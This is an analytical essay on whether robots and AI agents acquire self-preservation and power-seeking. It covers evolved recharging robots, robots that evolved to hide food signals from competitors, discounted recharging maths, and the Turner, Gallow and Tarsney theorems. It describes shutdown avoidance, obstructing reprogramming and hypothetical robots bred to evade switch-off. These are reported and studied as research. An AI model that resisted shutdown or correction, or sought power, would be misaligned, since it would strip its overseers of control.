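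The researchers left the robot running for ten days, going in only to replace burned-out bulbs. Over 240 generations, the robot ran longer under the best networks and spent less time on the patch. Floreano and Mondada then studied the best network of the last generation. Under its control, the robot drove around the arena at nearly full speed and returned to the charger when the battery was down to about 10%, or five steps from empty. It stayed only long enough to turn around and leave.

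In another test, the robot started from four places at the same distance from the charger. It avoided the black patch when its battery was full and drove straight there when it had about six steps of charge left. The hand-built robots with fading drives behaved much the same way, but their designers had written the formula that made the drive fade. Here, selection produced the pattern because time on the patch added nothing to the robot's score.

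The result was repeatable but fragile. When the researchers started again from different random networks, robots reached a similar level in 150 generations. But when the arena had small obstacles from the start, the robots never learned to return to the charger regularly. In another attempt, the researchers added the obstacles only after recharging had evolved. After almost 1,000 hours, the best robots could reach the charger from only a few starting positions.

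Recharging was just as useful in the arena with obstacles, since the battery and the score were the same. Thorstad's distinction between usefulness and pursuit therefore applies to evolution as well as to reasoning. A very useful habit can still fail to appear because the small changes evolution makes don't lead to it.

### Did the experimenters build it in after all?

Floreano and Mondada put a light above the charger and gave the robot sensors for the light, the black floor and the battery. Without these, the robot could hardly have found the charger on time, so a skeptic could say that they arranged for it to recharge. But the network began with random connections, and no one programmed it to approach the light when the battery was low. Grey Walter, by contrast, used a known property of the tortoise's circuit to bring it to the charger in its hutch.

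The more serious version of the objection is that adding up points over a robot's life rewards a longer life, even if the formula leaves survival out. If the researchers had divided each total by the number of steps the robot lasted, a robot that drove well for 50 steps and stopped would have scored as much as one that drove equally well for 150. Time spent recharging on the patch would then have slightly lowered a robot's score, so we would expect the habit not to evolve.

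That correctly explains why recharging evolved, but it describes instrumental value rather than a built-in drive. Recharging has instrumental value under any score that adds up results over time, such as the area of floor cleaned.

The experiment is consistent with the literal claim in the Scientific American essay, because these robots did go through a form of selection, but it is harder to reconcile with the reassurance the essay draws from that claim. The selection was artificial, took ten days, and favored robots that drove fast and stayed away from walls, yet the robots came to look after their batteries.

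Floreano and Mondada's experiment also weakens the comparison with domestication, because they were in the position of breeders and got a form of self-preservation they had not directly selected for. Boudry could reply that recharging isn't selfish and that breeders who disliked it could have subtracted points for it. This is true, but they would first have to notice the habit and then be willing to give up the extra driving it made possible.

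Other evolved robots are weaker evidence because they were scored on survival. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, a 2010 review by Floreano and Keller, describes prey robots that scored higher the longer they avoided a predator robot. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predator but could sense it only from less than half a centimeter away. Some generations of prey raced along the walls, and others waited for the predator and backed away from it. A simulation that Floreano ran in 1993 is more useful. The simulated agents were scored on the number of food items they ate, and they could eat only in a nest. They evolved to visit the nest regularly, although the visits themselves did not add to the score.

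### Did the robot work it out?

Floreano and Mondada described finding the charger and returning to it on time as "sub-goals created by the agent itself". If we take this literally, a network with five hidden units derived recharging as a subgoal, as Omohundro expected advanced AI to do.

In the researchers' recordings, one hidden unit showed low activity during most of the robot's driving. When the battery reached a critical level, the unit's activity rose steadily until the robot got to the charger. The researchers also placed the robot at many points in the arena and measured the same unit once at each. Neighboring points gave similar readings, so the readings formed a rough map of the arena, which changed with the direction the robot was facing. The researchers concluded that the robot did more than react to its sensors, because it had developed an internal representation of its surroundings.

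A map can help a robot reach a charger without containing any information about why it should go there. *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* describes two later tests that bear on this, using the best network from the same experiment. Floreano first disabled the charger and started the robot in the middle of the arena with its battery nearly empty. The robot drove to the black patch and moved around on it until the battery was flat. Floreano then moved the light to a different corner and left the charger where it was. The robot drove to the light and searched that corner in wider loops until it ran out of energy.

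A robot that recharged in order to keep driving would have had a reason to leave the broken charger, since it could still earn points with its last few steps. This test alone isn't decisive, because a robot that could plan might also wait for a while in case the charger started working again. The experiment's design is better evidence. A workstation calculated the score afterward, the network never received the score as an input, and the network's connections stayed the same throughout the robot's life. The robot therefore couldn't discover that recharging raised its score, or learn to stop recharging if that was no longer true.

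The habit did change when evolution resumed. Floreano moved the light to each of the other three corners in turn and restarted evolution from generation 240. With the light in either neighboring corner, evolution took about 20 generations to produce a robot as good as the earlier best one. With the light in the opposite corner, the best robots recovered even faster. Floreano thought that a few connections could reverse the internal map in that case, and that the population had kept enough variety to adapt.

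The adjustment took 20 generations of 100 robots, or 2,000 lives. A robot with a model of its situation could, in principle, have made it within one life by noticing that the light no longer marked the charger. By the definitions used here, the evolved habit is a selected tendency, because the sub-goal describes what selection favored rather than a goal the robot had.

This also limits how the robot would have responded to other threats. Like Allen, it would have treated a hand reaching for its switch as just another obstacle. Avoiding shutdown had never helped its ancestors leave more copies, so selection had produced no special response to the hand.

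### Evolution without a score

Floreano and Mondada suggested repeating their experiment without a fitness function and simply copying the robots that lived longest. Bredeche and Montanier (2010), in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, removed the experimenter's choice altogether. In their algorithm, mEDEA, no one ranks the robots, even by age. Each robot runs the same procedure:

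1. The robot loads a "genome", a list of numbers that defines its neural network.
2. While it moves around, it broadcasts the genome to any robot within a short distance and stores the genomes it receives.
3. After 400 steps it deletes its own genome, picks one of the stored ones at random, changes it slightly and starts again.
4. If it has received no genomes, it stops and waits until an active robot comes close enough to send one.

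The random choice in the third step favors no particular genome. Selection occurs because a genome that brings its robot near many others ends up in more of their lists. A genome whose robot stays in a corner disappears after 400 steps.

For the first 75 generations, the 100 simulated robots needed no energy. After that, each step used one unit of energy, and a robot that reached zero stopped and lost its genome. The arena held 2,000 food items that each provided 100 units, and a robot could store up to 400 units, enough for one generation. Eaten items took between 400 and 4,000 steps to grow back, taking longest when all the robots were active.

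The number of active robots fell after the change and then recovered as genomes that collected food spread through the population. The population died out in 3 of the 100 runs. The evolved robots traveled long distances, which kept them from getting stuck where the food had run out. Under some conditions they drove toward food they had detected, and they preferred areas with few obstacles when their energy was low.

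The recovery might have had other causes, so the researchers tested the genomes directly. They took one genome from each of ten generations, put each into ten robots, turned off mutation and let the genomes compete for 100 generations. In more than 1,000 of these contests, later genomes generally took over more robots than early ones did.

After the change, the robots' average energy balance rose and settled around zero, so they collected about as much energy as they used and didn't build up reserves. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues explain in their fuller account, *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, that a robot which spends too much time collecting food may miss chances to meet others. Limited storage also left little room for hoarding, as it did with the hand-built robots.

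Nobody gave these robots a final goal, either in their controllers or in a fitness function. They still evolved to gather energy, because a robot that runs out of energy can't spread its genome. This is the clearest case here of a convergent tendency that serves no goal. The robots also evolved through the kind of blind selection that Boudry exempts, so he could accept the result without changing his view.

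In a second experiment, Bredeche and colleagues put a "sun" at one end of the arena and gave the robots its distance and direction. The sun supplied no energy, and reaching it had no effect on a robot. They examined one run for each of 213 combinations of population size and communication range. The population came to drive toward the sun in 59% of runs and away from it in 8%. Among runs with populations of 50 or more, 85% ended with all the robots heading for the sun.

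The sun was useful as a meeting place. Once many robots were going there, any genome that sent its robot to the same spot had plenty of other robots nearby to copy it. Another landmark would presumably have worked just as well, though an observer might conclude that the robots valued the sun.

The team then repeated this experiment with up to 20 physical robots, each about seven centimeters across. The run they analyzed most closely used 19 robots. An early habit of driving to the sun broke down after 400 seconds, and the number of active robots dropped to eight. The habit then returned, and all 19 became active. When someone moved the sun to the other end, the number fell to 14, then recovered to 18 as the robots followed it. These runs show that selection without a score can work on real machines. Because they had no food or simulated energy, they don't show that it makes the machines look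 after their batteries.

### Hiding food from competitors

The ecosystem that Steels and McFarland designed in Brussels included a plan for a charging robot to turn off the station's light so that a competitor couldn't find it. Fifteen years later, a similar behavior evolved in simulated robots without anyone planning it.

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) put groups of ten robots in an arena three meters square. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the colored paper underneath. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away.

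The robots could also emit blue light, which the others could see. They were neither rewarded nor penalized for emitting it. In one version of the experiment, the researchers made every robot light up at random half the time. As the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, more and more of the blue light came from near the food. The robots then evolved to approach blue light because it led them to food.

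In the other version, each robot's network controlled its light. For the first few generations, the robots lit up at random, and the light again revealed the location of the food. The amount of information it carried peaked at generation 16. After that, the robots lit up less, especially near the food, and the information fell sharply until about generation 46. The researchers ran 500 generations in 20 separate populations. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never emitted light near the food.

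Concealment never became complete. In those same generations, 11.2% of the robots lit up more than half the time they were near the food. According to Mitri and colleagues, as blue light became a poorer guide to food, robots paid less attention to it, so a robot that lit up near the food attracted fewer competitors and lost less. Selection against the light therefore weakened before it had removed every robot that used it.

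Of the evolved robots described here, these come closest to guarding a resource against others. The researchers rewarded the robots for being near food, which explains their attraction to it, but the score had no term for the light or for keeping others away. Selection still favored staying dark near the food, because a crowd drawn by a robot's light could push it out.

The robots had no way to represent what another robot knew, though someone watching might call them deceptive. Their networks connected 11 inputs directly to 3 outputs, with no hidden units and no memory. A network like that can still produce less light when the floor sensor detects the food's paper disk. The experiment used a physics simulation of real robots, and the researchers supplied both the light and the shortage of space. If all ten robots had been able to feed without getting in one another's way, there would have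 been much less reason for concealment to evolve.

### When a robot calculates whether to recharge

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, disagrees with Zador and LeCun. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Hinton says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize it needs to survive. This argument doesn't depend on selection, because self-preservation would be a subgoal the agent derives from its other goals. But whether an agent needs to survive depends on what it is trying to achieve and how soon.

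Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, worked out this dependence for a robot that has to travel between a charger and a place of work. The robot earns reward only while working, and a reward is worth less the later it comes. They described the robot and its owner as "indifferent to the lifespan" of the robot and interested only in the total reward, and saw this as a key difference between robots and animals.

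In their model, a sensible robot stops working at one of two moments. It can stop when it has just enough energy left to reach the charger, or it can work until the battery is empty and never move again. Stopping any earlier would delay reward for no benefit. Under the heading "Suicide or live forever?", they compared the two totals:

keep recharging: R₀ ÷ (1 − βᵀ)

work until the battery is empty: R₀ + R₊

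R₀ is the reward from the first period of work. β is the discount factor, like γ in Q-learning, and T is the number of steps in a full cycle of working, traveling and recharging. R₊ is the extra reward the robot gets if it spends the energy for the trip to the charger on work instead. The robot should choose whichever total is larger. If recharging is better after the first period of work, it is better after every later one, because the discount has the same effect from any starting point.

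A small example shows how much depends on the discount. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step of work, its battery lasts 10 steps, and recharging takes 2 steps. We first assume that the charger is right where the robot works, so it doesn't have to save energy for a trip. With a discount factor of 0.95, each reward is worth 5% less than it would have been one step earlier. The two policies are worth:

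never recharge: 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹ ≈ 8.0

always recharge: 8.03 ÷ (1 − 0.95¹²) ≈ 17.5

Recharging more than doubles the value of the robot's work, so a robot that can do this calculation will recharge.

With a discount factor of 0.5, each reward is worth half as much as it would have been a step earlier. The first reward after recharging comes 12 steps after the robot's very first reward, so it is worth only 1/4,096 as much. Never recharging is worth 1.9980 and always recharging is worth 1.9985, so the robot gains almost nothing by continuing to exist.

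If the charger is farther away, the robot may do better by not recharging. Suppose it has to stop working after 9 steps so that it can use its last unit of energy to reach the charger, and the 2 recharging steps include the trip back. The last column of the table gives the value of recharging in this case.

| Discount factor | Never recharge | Always recharge, charger at work | Always recharge, charger one step away |
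|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.03 | 17.46 | 16.09 |
| 0.8 | 4.46 | 4.79 | 4.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.9980 | 1.9985 | 1.9966 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the robot with the distant charger should now work until its battery is empty, gaining one more step of work but losing all later work. Recharging is the better policy only when the discount factor is above about 0.69.

Wawerla and Vaughan found the same switch in a simulation of an office robot that took about 85 seconds to travel between work and charger. Their formulas put the switch at a discount factor of 0.9979 per second, which halves a reward's value about every five and a half minutes. The simulation agreed closely. They suggested that letting the battery run down might be the right choice in a real rescue mission, where energy for the return trip could be better spent on the rescue.

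The calculation also puts a limit on how much energy the robot should collect. With a discount factor of 0.9997 per second, the best charging time according to the formulas was 1,219 seconds, or about 20 minutes. The best time in the simulation was 1,170 seconds. A full charge would have taken 84 minutes. A robot that recharges for the sake of its work should therefore leave with its battery about a quarter full, because charging longer delays the reward by more than the extra energy is worth. More energy is useful to this robot, as Omohundro argues, but only up to a point that depends on its goal.

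Recharging is a derived subgoal here only if the robot does the calculation itself. An engineer could evaluate the formulas once and store the result as a battery threshold, which would make recharging a built-in drive. Alternatively, the robot could measure its own rates of energy use and evaluate the formulas. Wawerla and Vaughan thought both approaches were practical.

A robot that calculates has a clear advantage over one that learns by trial and error: with a good enough model, it can work out what would happen if its battery ran out without ever running it down. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, a doctoral thesis on the same problem, notes that a single robot can't safely learn to manage its energy by making mistakes, because one bad mistake leaves it without power. The Lausanne experiment avoided this difficulty by running thousands of networks and discarding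 the failures.

The two kinds of robot also respond differently when an owner's priorities change. Wawerla and Vaughan pointed out that the owner can adjust a robot's behavior by changing the discount factor. If the owner of the robot with the distant charger lowers the factor from 0.95 to 0.5, and the robot repeats its calculation, it will stop recharging on its next cycle. If the owner of an evolved Khepera decides that only the next few seconds matter, the robot will still go to the black patch when its battery is low.

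## Do the power-seeking theorems cover a system with no utility function?

The best-known theorems on instrumental convergence started with agents that maximize a reward, but a later version can cover a system with no utility function. It applies to any system with settings that determine which end result the system brings about. Most reactive controllers don't meet this condition, but the engineers who build them usually do, and so does artificial evolution.

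### Optimal policies and open options

Zador, LeCun and other skeptics thought that people worry about power-seeking machines because they imagine machines are like people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) looked for an argument that involves no psychology. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ.

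Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The average runs over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't affect, and the fraction in front turns a total into an amount per step.

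Suppose we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. An agent in a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because it gets that state's reward forever and the average reward is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such rewards.

The theorems then count reward functions. We take any reward function R and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. Turner and colleagues call the resulting set the orbit of R. Now suppose that an agent can choose between actions a and a′, which lead into separate parts of the environment. Suppose also that the possible futures after a include a copy of the possible futures after a′, with different states in the same pattern. Then for every R and every discount factor:

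|{R′ in the orbit of R : a is optimal, a′ is not}| ≥ |{R′ in the orbit of R : a′ is optimal, a is not}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of". In words, the action that keeps more options open is better for at least as many versions of the goal as the other action is.

Shutdown is the extreme case, because an agent that enters a shutdown state has only one possible future. Turner and colleagues considered an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future and could settle permanently in at least two states besides shutdown. They proved that for most reward functions, in the same counting sense, avoiding shutdown is optimal for this agent.

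A move that gives an agent more power isn't always more likely to be optimal, so the result isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which one move gave the agent more power than another (3/4 against 2/3). When they drew the rewards at random, the move that gave less power was optimal twice as often.

Applying the theorems to a behavior-based robot raises two problems. The robot has no reward function to shuffle, and it doesn't behave optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged a form of the second problem, cautioning that trained policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the whole state.

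### A version without optimality

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed both requirements. They started with the video game Pac-Man, cut down to three possible endings. Either a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent gives the three endings utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and picks the highest. There are six ways to hand out those numbers:

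| Death | Cherry | Apple | What the agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

There is one way to die and two ways to survive, so four of the six arrangements favor survival. An agent that picked the ending with the lowest utility would also survive in four of the six.

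The agent doesn't even need a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli also described a chooser whose only setting is a number from 1 to 6. At 1 it picks death, and at any other number it picks survival. It doesn't compare outcomes, yet five of its six settings result in survival.

The general theorem covers any setting θ that someone can rearrange, such as a list of utilities or the position of a dial. The orbit of θ is the set of all its rearrangements. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the system picks something from A when its setting is θ. The system is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B. If n different rearrangements do this, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then in every orbit:

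number of settings with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ) ≥ n × number of settings with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ)

In the Pac-Man table, the proof matches each setting that favors death with two that favor survival. In the first row the agent picks death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives the third row, and swapping those of death and the apple gives the last row. The same two swaps turn the second row into the fourth and fifth. No row is produced twice, so at least twice as many settings favor survival as favor death. The general proof does the same with n rearrangements in place of two swaps.

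The theorem does exclude systems that aren't retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a "stubborn" chooser that picks death whatever its setting, so no rearrangement changes what it does.

### Choosing actions or choosing outcomes

A system can be retargetable over actions, over outcomes, or over both, and the two kinds of retargeting have opposite effects on survival.

Turner and Tadepalli explain this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player starts with five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every action except down is fatal. If an agent attaches a reward to each action and picks the action with the highest reward, four times as many arrangements of the rewards lead to a fatal action as to the safe one. If it attaches its rewards to final results instead, most arrangements lead it to choose down,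 because it has to be alive to reach nearly all of those results. Turner and Tadepalli also considered an agent whose reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so for most rewards this agent leaves the room.

In a footnote they compare the two cases to driving. Turning the steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination.

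The same arithmetic applies to a robot at the top of a staircase. Suppose it has five possible actions, and only backing up will keep it from falling. A reactive controller has a table that links each condition to an action, and one row gives the action for a drop ahead. An engineer can shuffle the connections between the table and the five actions in 120 ways. In 24 of them the row for a drop leads to backing up, and in the other 96 the robot falls.

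Now suppose the robot has a planner that assigns utilities to five end results: lying at the bottom of the stairs, or being in one of four rooms upstairs. The planner works out which action leads to the result with the highest utility. Here too, an engineer can assign five different utilities in 120 ways. The bottom of the stairs has the highest utility in 24 of them. In the other 96, the robot backs up, because it can't get to any of the rooms otherwise.

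| What the engineer shuffles | Robot backs up | Robot falls |
|---|---|---|
| Links from conditions to actions | 24 | 96 |
| Utilities of end results | 96 | 24 |

Retargeting over actions doesn't favor destruction in general. If four of the five actions had been safe, 96 of the 120 rewirings would have kept the robot upstairs, but only because most of its actions happened to be harmless at that spot. A working robot meets more than one hazard. Suppose it meets ten kinds, each with its own row in the table and four safe actions out of five. If the engineer fills in the rows at random, the chance that all ten responses are safe is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The planner doesn't depend on luck in this way, because a single assignment of utilities determines how it responds to all ten hazards.

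Turner and Tadepalli listed retargetability over actions among the cases where their results need not cause alarm, calling it "less concerning, but also less practically useful". An owner can send the planning robot to a different room by changing one number, but to do the same with the reactive robot, somebody has to work out which rows of the table to change.

### Rewiring a subsumption robot

Turner and Tadepalli don't discuss subsumption robots, so applying their distinction to one is an inference from their definitions.

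Allen's two lowest layers work like the table at the top of the stairs. If an engineer reversed the repulsive force, Allen would drive toward walls and people, and no other module would correct for it. Most changes to these layers would make the robot worse at avoiding damage, and nothing in the wiring favors the few that wouldn't.

Herbert's navigation rules are a less obvious case, because changing them changes where the robot ends up. If Connell had changed "left" to "right" in the rule for southbound doors, Herbert would have visited different offices. But Herbert had settings only for which way to turn, and none for which office to visit. To send it to a particular office, Connell would have had to choose the destination himself and work out from a floor plan which turns led there.

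Some behavior-based robots do have settings that specify an outcome. Allen's top layer stored a destination as a heading and a distance, and Toto had a button for each landmark. Suppose Toto is at a junction with one landmark to the left and four to the right, and someone at the end of the left-hand corridor switches off any robot that arrives. Four of the five buttons send Toto right, so four of the five settings avoid shutdown. This is a smaller version of the Pac-Man count, even though Toto has no utility function.

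This isn't much self-preservation, however. Toto takes the shortest route on its map, which contains only landmarks and the links between them. If the person with the switch stood on the shortest route to one of the landmarks on the right, Toto would still go that way and be switched off before it arrived, because the person isn't on its map. Its buttons set outcomes only as long as the trip goes as the map predicts.

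Maes's network fits the theorem better. Strengthening one of its goals changes which outcome the robot works toward, through whichever modules can help. The robot is therefore retargetable over outcomes, even though it has several goals and no single utility function. If the designer has listed a charged battery as a condition for every goal, most settings of the goal strengths favor charging when the battery is low.

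### The designer as part of the agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If Herbert isn't retargetable over outcomes but Connell's redesigns of Herbert are, this definition gives a precise way to say which system is pursuing the goal.

Their example is a mouse on a patch of ice with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is:

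0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it goes right. The experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If it starts going left, its behavior depends on where its actions lead, and it is seeking the cheese. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe very effectively, but it fails the same kind of test because it would not change to fit a wider pipe.

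The mouse needs a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenters secretly moved the cheese for a single trial, even a clever mouse would go the wrong way.

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooling device, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same reasoning applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy no longer adapts once training stops, so the agent is the training process, not the policy it produces.

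Herbert fails the test, as the thermostat does. If someone reversed the connections to its wheels, it would drive away from cans until Connell fixed it. The evolved charging robot also failed when Floreano moved the light away from the charger, but the evolutionary process passed within about 20 generations.

Turner and Tadepalli similarly attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the policy it produces. An experimenter retargets evolution by changing the fitness function. If scoring well on most of the fitness functions an experimenter might choose requires a long working life, then most of them will produce robots that stay in operation, even though each finished robot's controller is a fixed network that can't be retargeted. The theorem can apply to a robot without a central goal because it describes how selection puts a tendency into the controller and doesn't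 require the controller to reason.

The training has to be good enough for this to happen. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, a learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Changing the value of a sword in another room therefore made no difference to what it learned, so DQN wasn't retargetable toward leaving. Floreano and Mondada seem to have met the same limit when recharging failed to evolve in an arena with obstacles. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and so to produce these tendencies more often.

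Retargetability is sufficient for power-seeking tendencies, but they can arise without it. Bredeche and Montanier's robots gathered energy even though they evolved with no fitness function, and so with no score to rearrange.

One could object that including the designer makes the definition too generous, since almost any tool would then be part of an agent. Kenton and colleagues accept that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. For safety, it matters how quickly the whole system can adapt and whether a person has to agree to the change. Someone who switches Herbert off has only Herbert to deal with. Connell could have redesigned Herbert to avoid the switch, but he would have had to choose to.

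Artificial evolution needs no such decision. Suppose researchers bred robots for thousands of generations and occasionally switched one off mid-run, which lowered its score. Robots that happened to keep away from people would score higher and leave more copies, even though every controller would still be a fixed network with no concept of a switch.

### Does counting settings predict anything?

Thorstad doubts that these counts predict how an agent will behave, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime, but doesn't make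 him more likely to commit a crime.

Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this, noting that some rearrangements of a reward function may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They claimed that without such information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking.

This objection applies to both rows of the staircase table. Engineers don't connect wires at random, and the first layer Brooks built into Allen avoided collisions, so the 96 rewirings that send a reactive robot down the stairs don't show that reactive robots tend to fall down stairs. The count over actions does show that the structure of a reactive controller gives us no reason to expect self-preservation. If we find it in such a robot, we should look for the person or selection process that put it there.

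The count over outcomes has the same weakness, but for robots the missing information mostly strengthens the case. We know roughly what people want robots to do, such as clean floors, deliver parcels and map corridors, and a broken robot can't do any of these jobs. A survey of customers would probably favor working robots by much more than four to one. But the prediction would then depend on what customers want and no longer on symmetry.

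Thorstad also argues that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' example with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can't leave once it enters. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering. Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem then have two unattractive choices. They can accept the conclusion, which would mean we could make dangerous agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, which would mean that counting states was never a good guide to what agents want.

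This can easily happen in the Pac-Man example. If the game had five different death screens and an agent could value each one differently, there would be seven endings, and death would come first in five of the seven arrangements. Likewise, if a robot could land at the bottom of the staircase in 10 different positions and we counted each as a separate outcome, the planner would prefer to fall in 10 of 14 cases.

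For robots, a reasonable answer is to count only the differences that matter to whoever sets the goals. Buyers don't choose a robot for the position it lands in after a fall. In artificial evolution, the fitness function determines which differences count, and it gives all ten positions the same score unless the experimenter has written in a difference. This answer relies on facts about a particular designer or score. Thorstad concludes more broadly that arguments about power-seeking need more assumptions of this kind, such as technical assumptions about a system's architecture.

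He also distinguishes avoiding shutdown from accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues proved results about avoiding shutdown but offered only a conjecture about accumulating resources. Their theorems don't predict hoarding, so the robots that stopped gathering energy once their batteries were full are not evidence against the theorems.

### How strong are the tendencies?

Even for agents that do maximize expected utility, the effects may be small. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what we can predict about its choices. If Sia has n options, Gallow counts an option as favored when Sia picks it with a probability above 1/n. Even by this weak standard, Gallow found no general bias toward survival, cognitive improvement, new technology or resources, which make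 up most of Bostrom's list. For example, if Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the store as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

Gallow did find that Sia is somewhat more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, that leave its desires unchanged, or that give it more options later.

A small example shows how weak the first of these can be. Suppose Sia can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin flip between two others, and we draw the value of each outcome at random between 0 and 1. Sia picks the coin flip about 29% of the time and each certain outcome about 35% of the time. Without bias, each figure would be about 33%. The bias disappears if Sia has only one certain outcome and the coin flip to choose from.

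The bias toward having more choices later is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. It will often favor survival, because a destroyed agent can make no further choices, but Gallow treats it as different from a bias toward survival itself. An agent kept running in a locked room with nothing to do has no more choices than one that has been switched off.

The bias toward keeping desires the same is relevant to goal persistence. It would give Sia a reason to obstruct someone trying to reprogram it, but no reason to obstruct someone trying to switch it off. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow explained that not wanting one's desires changed is different from wanting to keep them. An agent that dies hasn't kept its desires, but it hasn't changed them either.

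Gallow's results don't help predict what a subsumption robot will do, because they are about agents that rank their options by expected utility. Most existing technology can be described as having desires only loosely and metaphorically, and Gallow thinks it fair to ask why smarter technology should be any different, but raises this question at the start of the paper only to set it aside. The results do apply to a robot with a planner. In principle, they also apply to a designer whose goals are unknown to us, though we usually know what engineers built a robot to do.

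### When power-seeking is predictable

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, but reaches a more favorable conclusion. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first, and may accept some loss or risk to get there.

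This gives a simple argument for survival. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. If we idealize a little, a surviving agent can bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can usually bring about others. Survival is therefore at least as good as destruction, whatever the agent wants.

The idealization matters for robots because a robot usually has to give something up to stay in operation. Wawerla and Vaughan's robot could use its last energy for work or for the trip to its charger, but not both, so each choice offered some lotteries that the other did not.

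This kind of difficulty is unavoidable, because Tarsney proved that no ranking of positions by power can both cover every case and predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes does better in the first position, where it is certain to get one of them, than in the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. So we can't say which position is more powerful without knowing something about what the agent wants.

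The predictions become more reliable as an agent gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every goal is easier to achieve with that much power, so an agent with a good chance of getting it has a strong reason to try, unless trying would mean giving up a great deal or the agent can already expect to get most of what it wants. In a world where many agents compete and none can expect to get close to absolute power, knowing that power is useful may not help much in predicting what any of them will do.

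Robots that calculate whether to recharge are in this second situation. Recharging gives an office robot a few more hours of work but doesn't greatly increase what it can control. To predict whether the robot will recharge, an engineer has to look at its particular job, the distance to the charger and its discount factor.

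## Do many competing behaviors add up to one goal-seeker?

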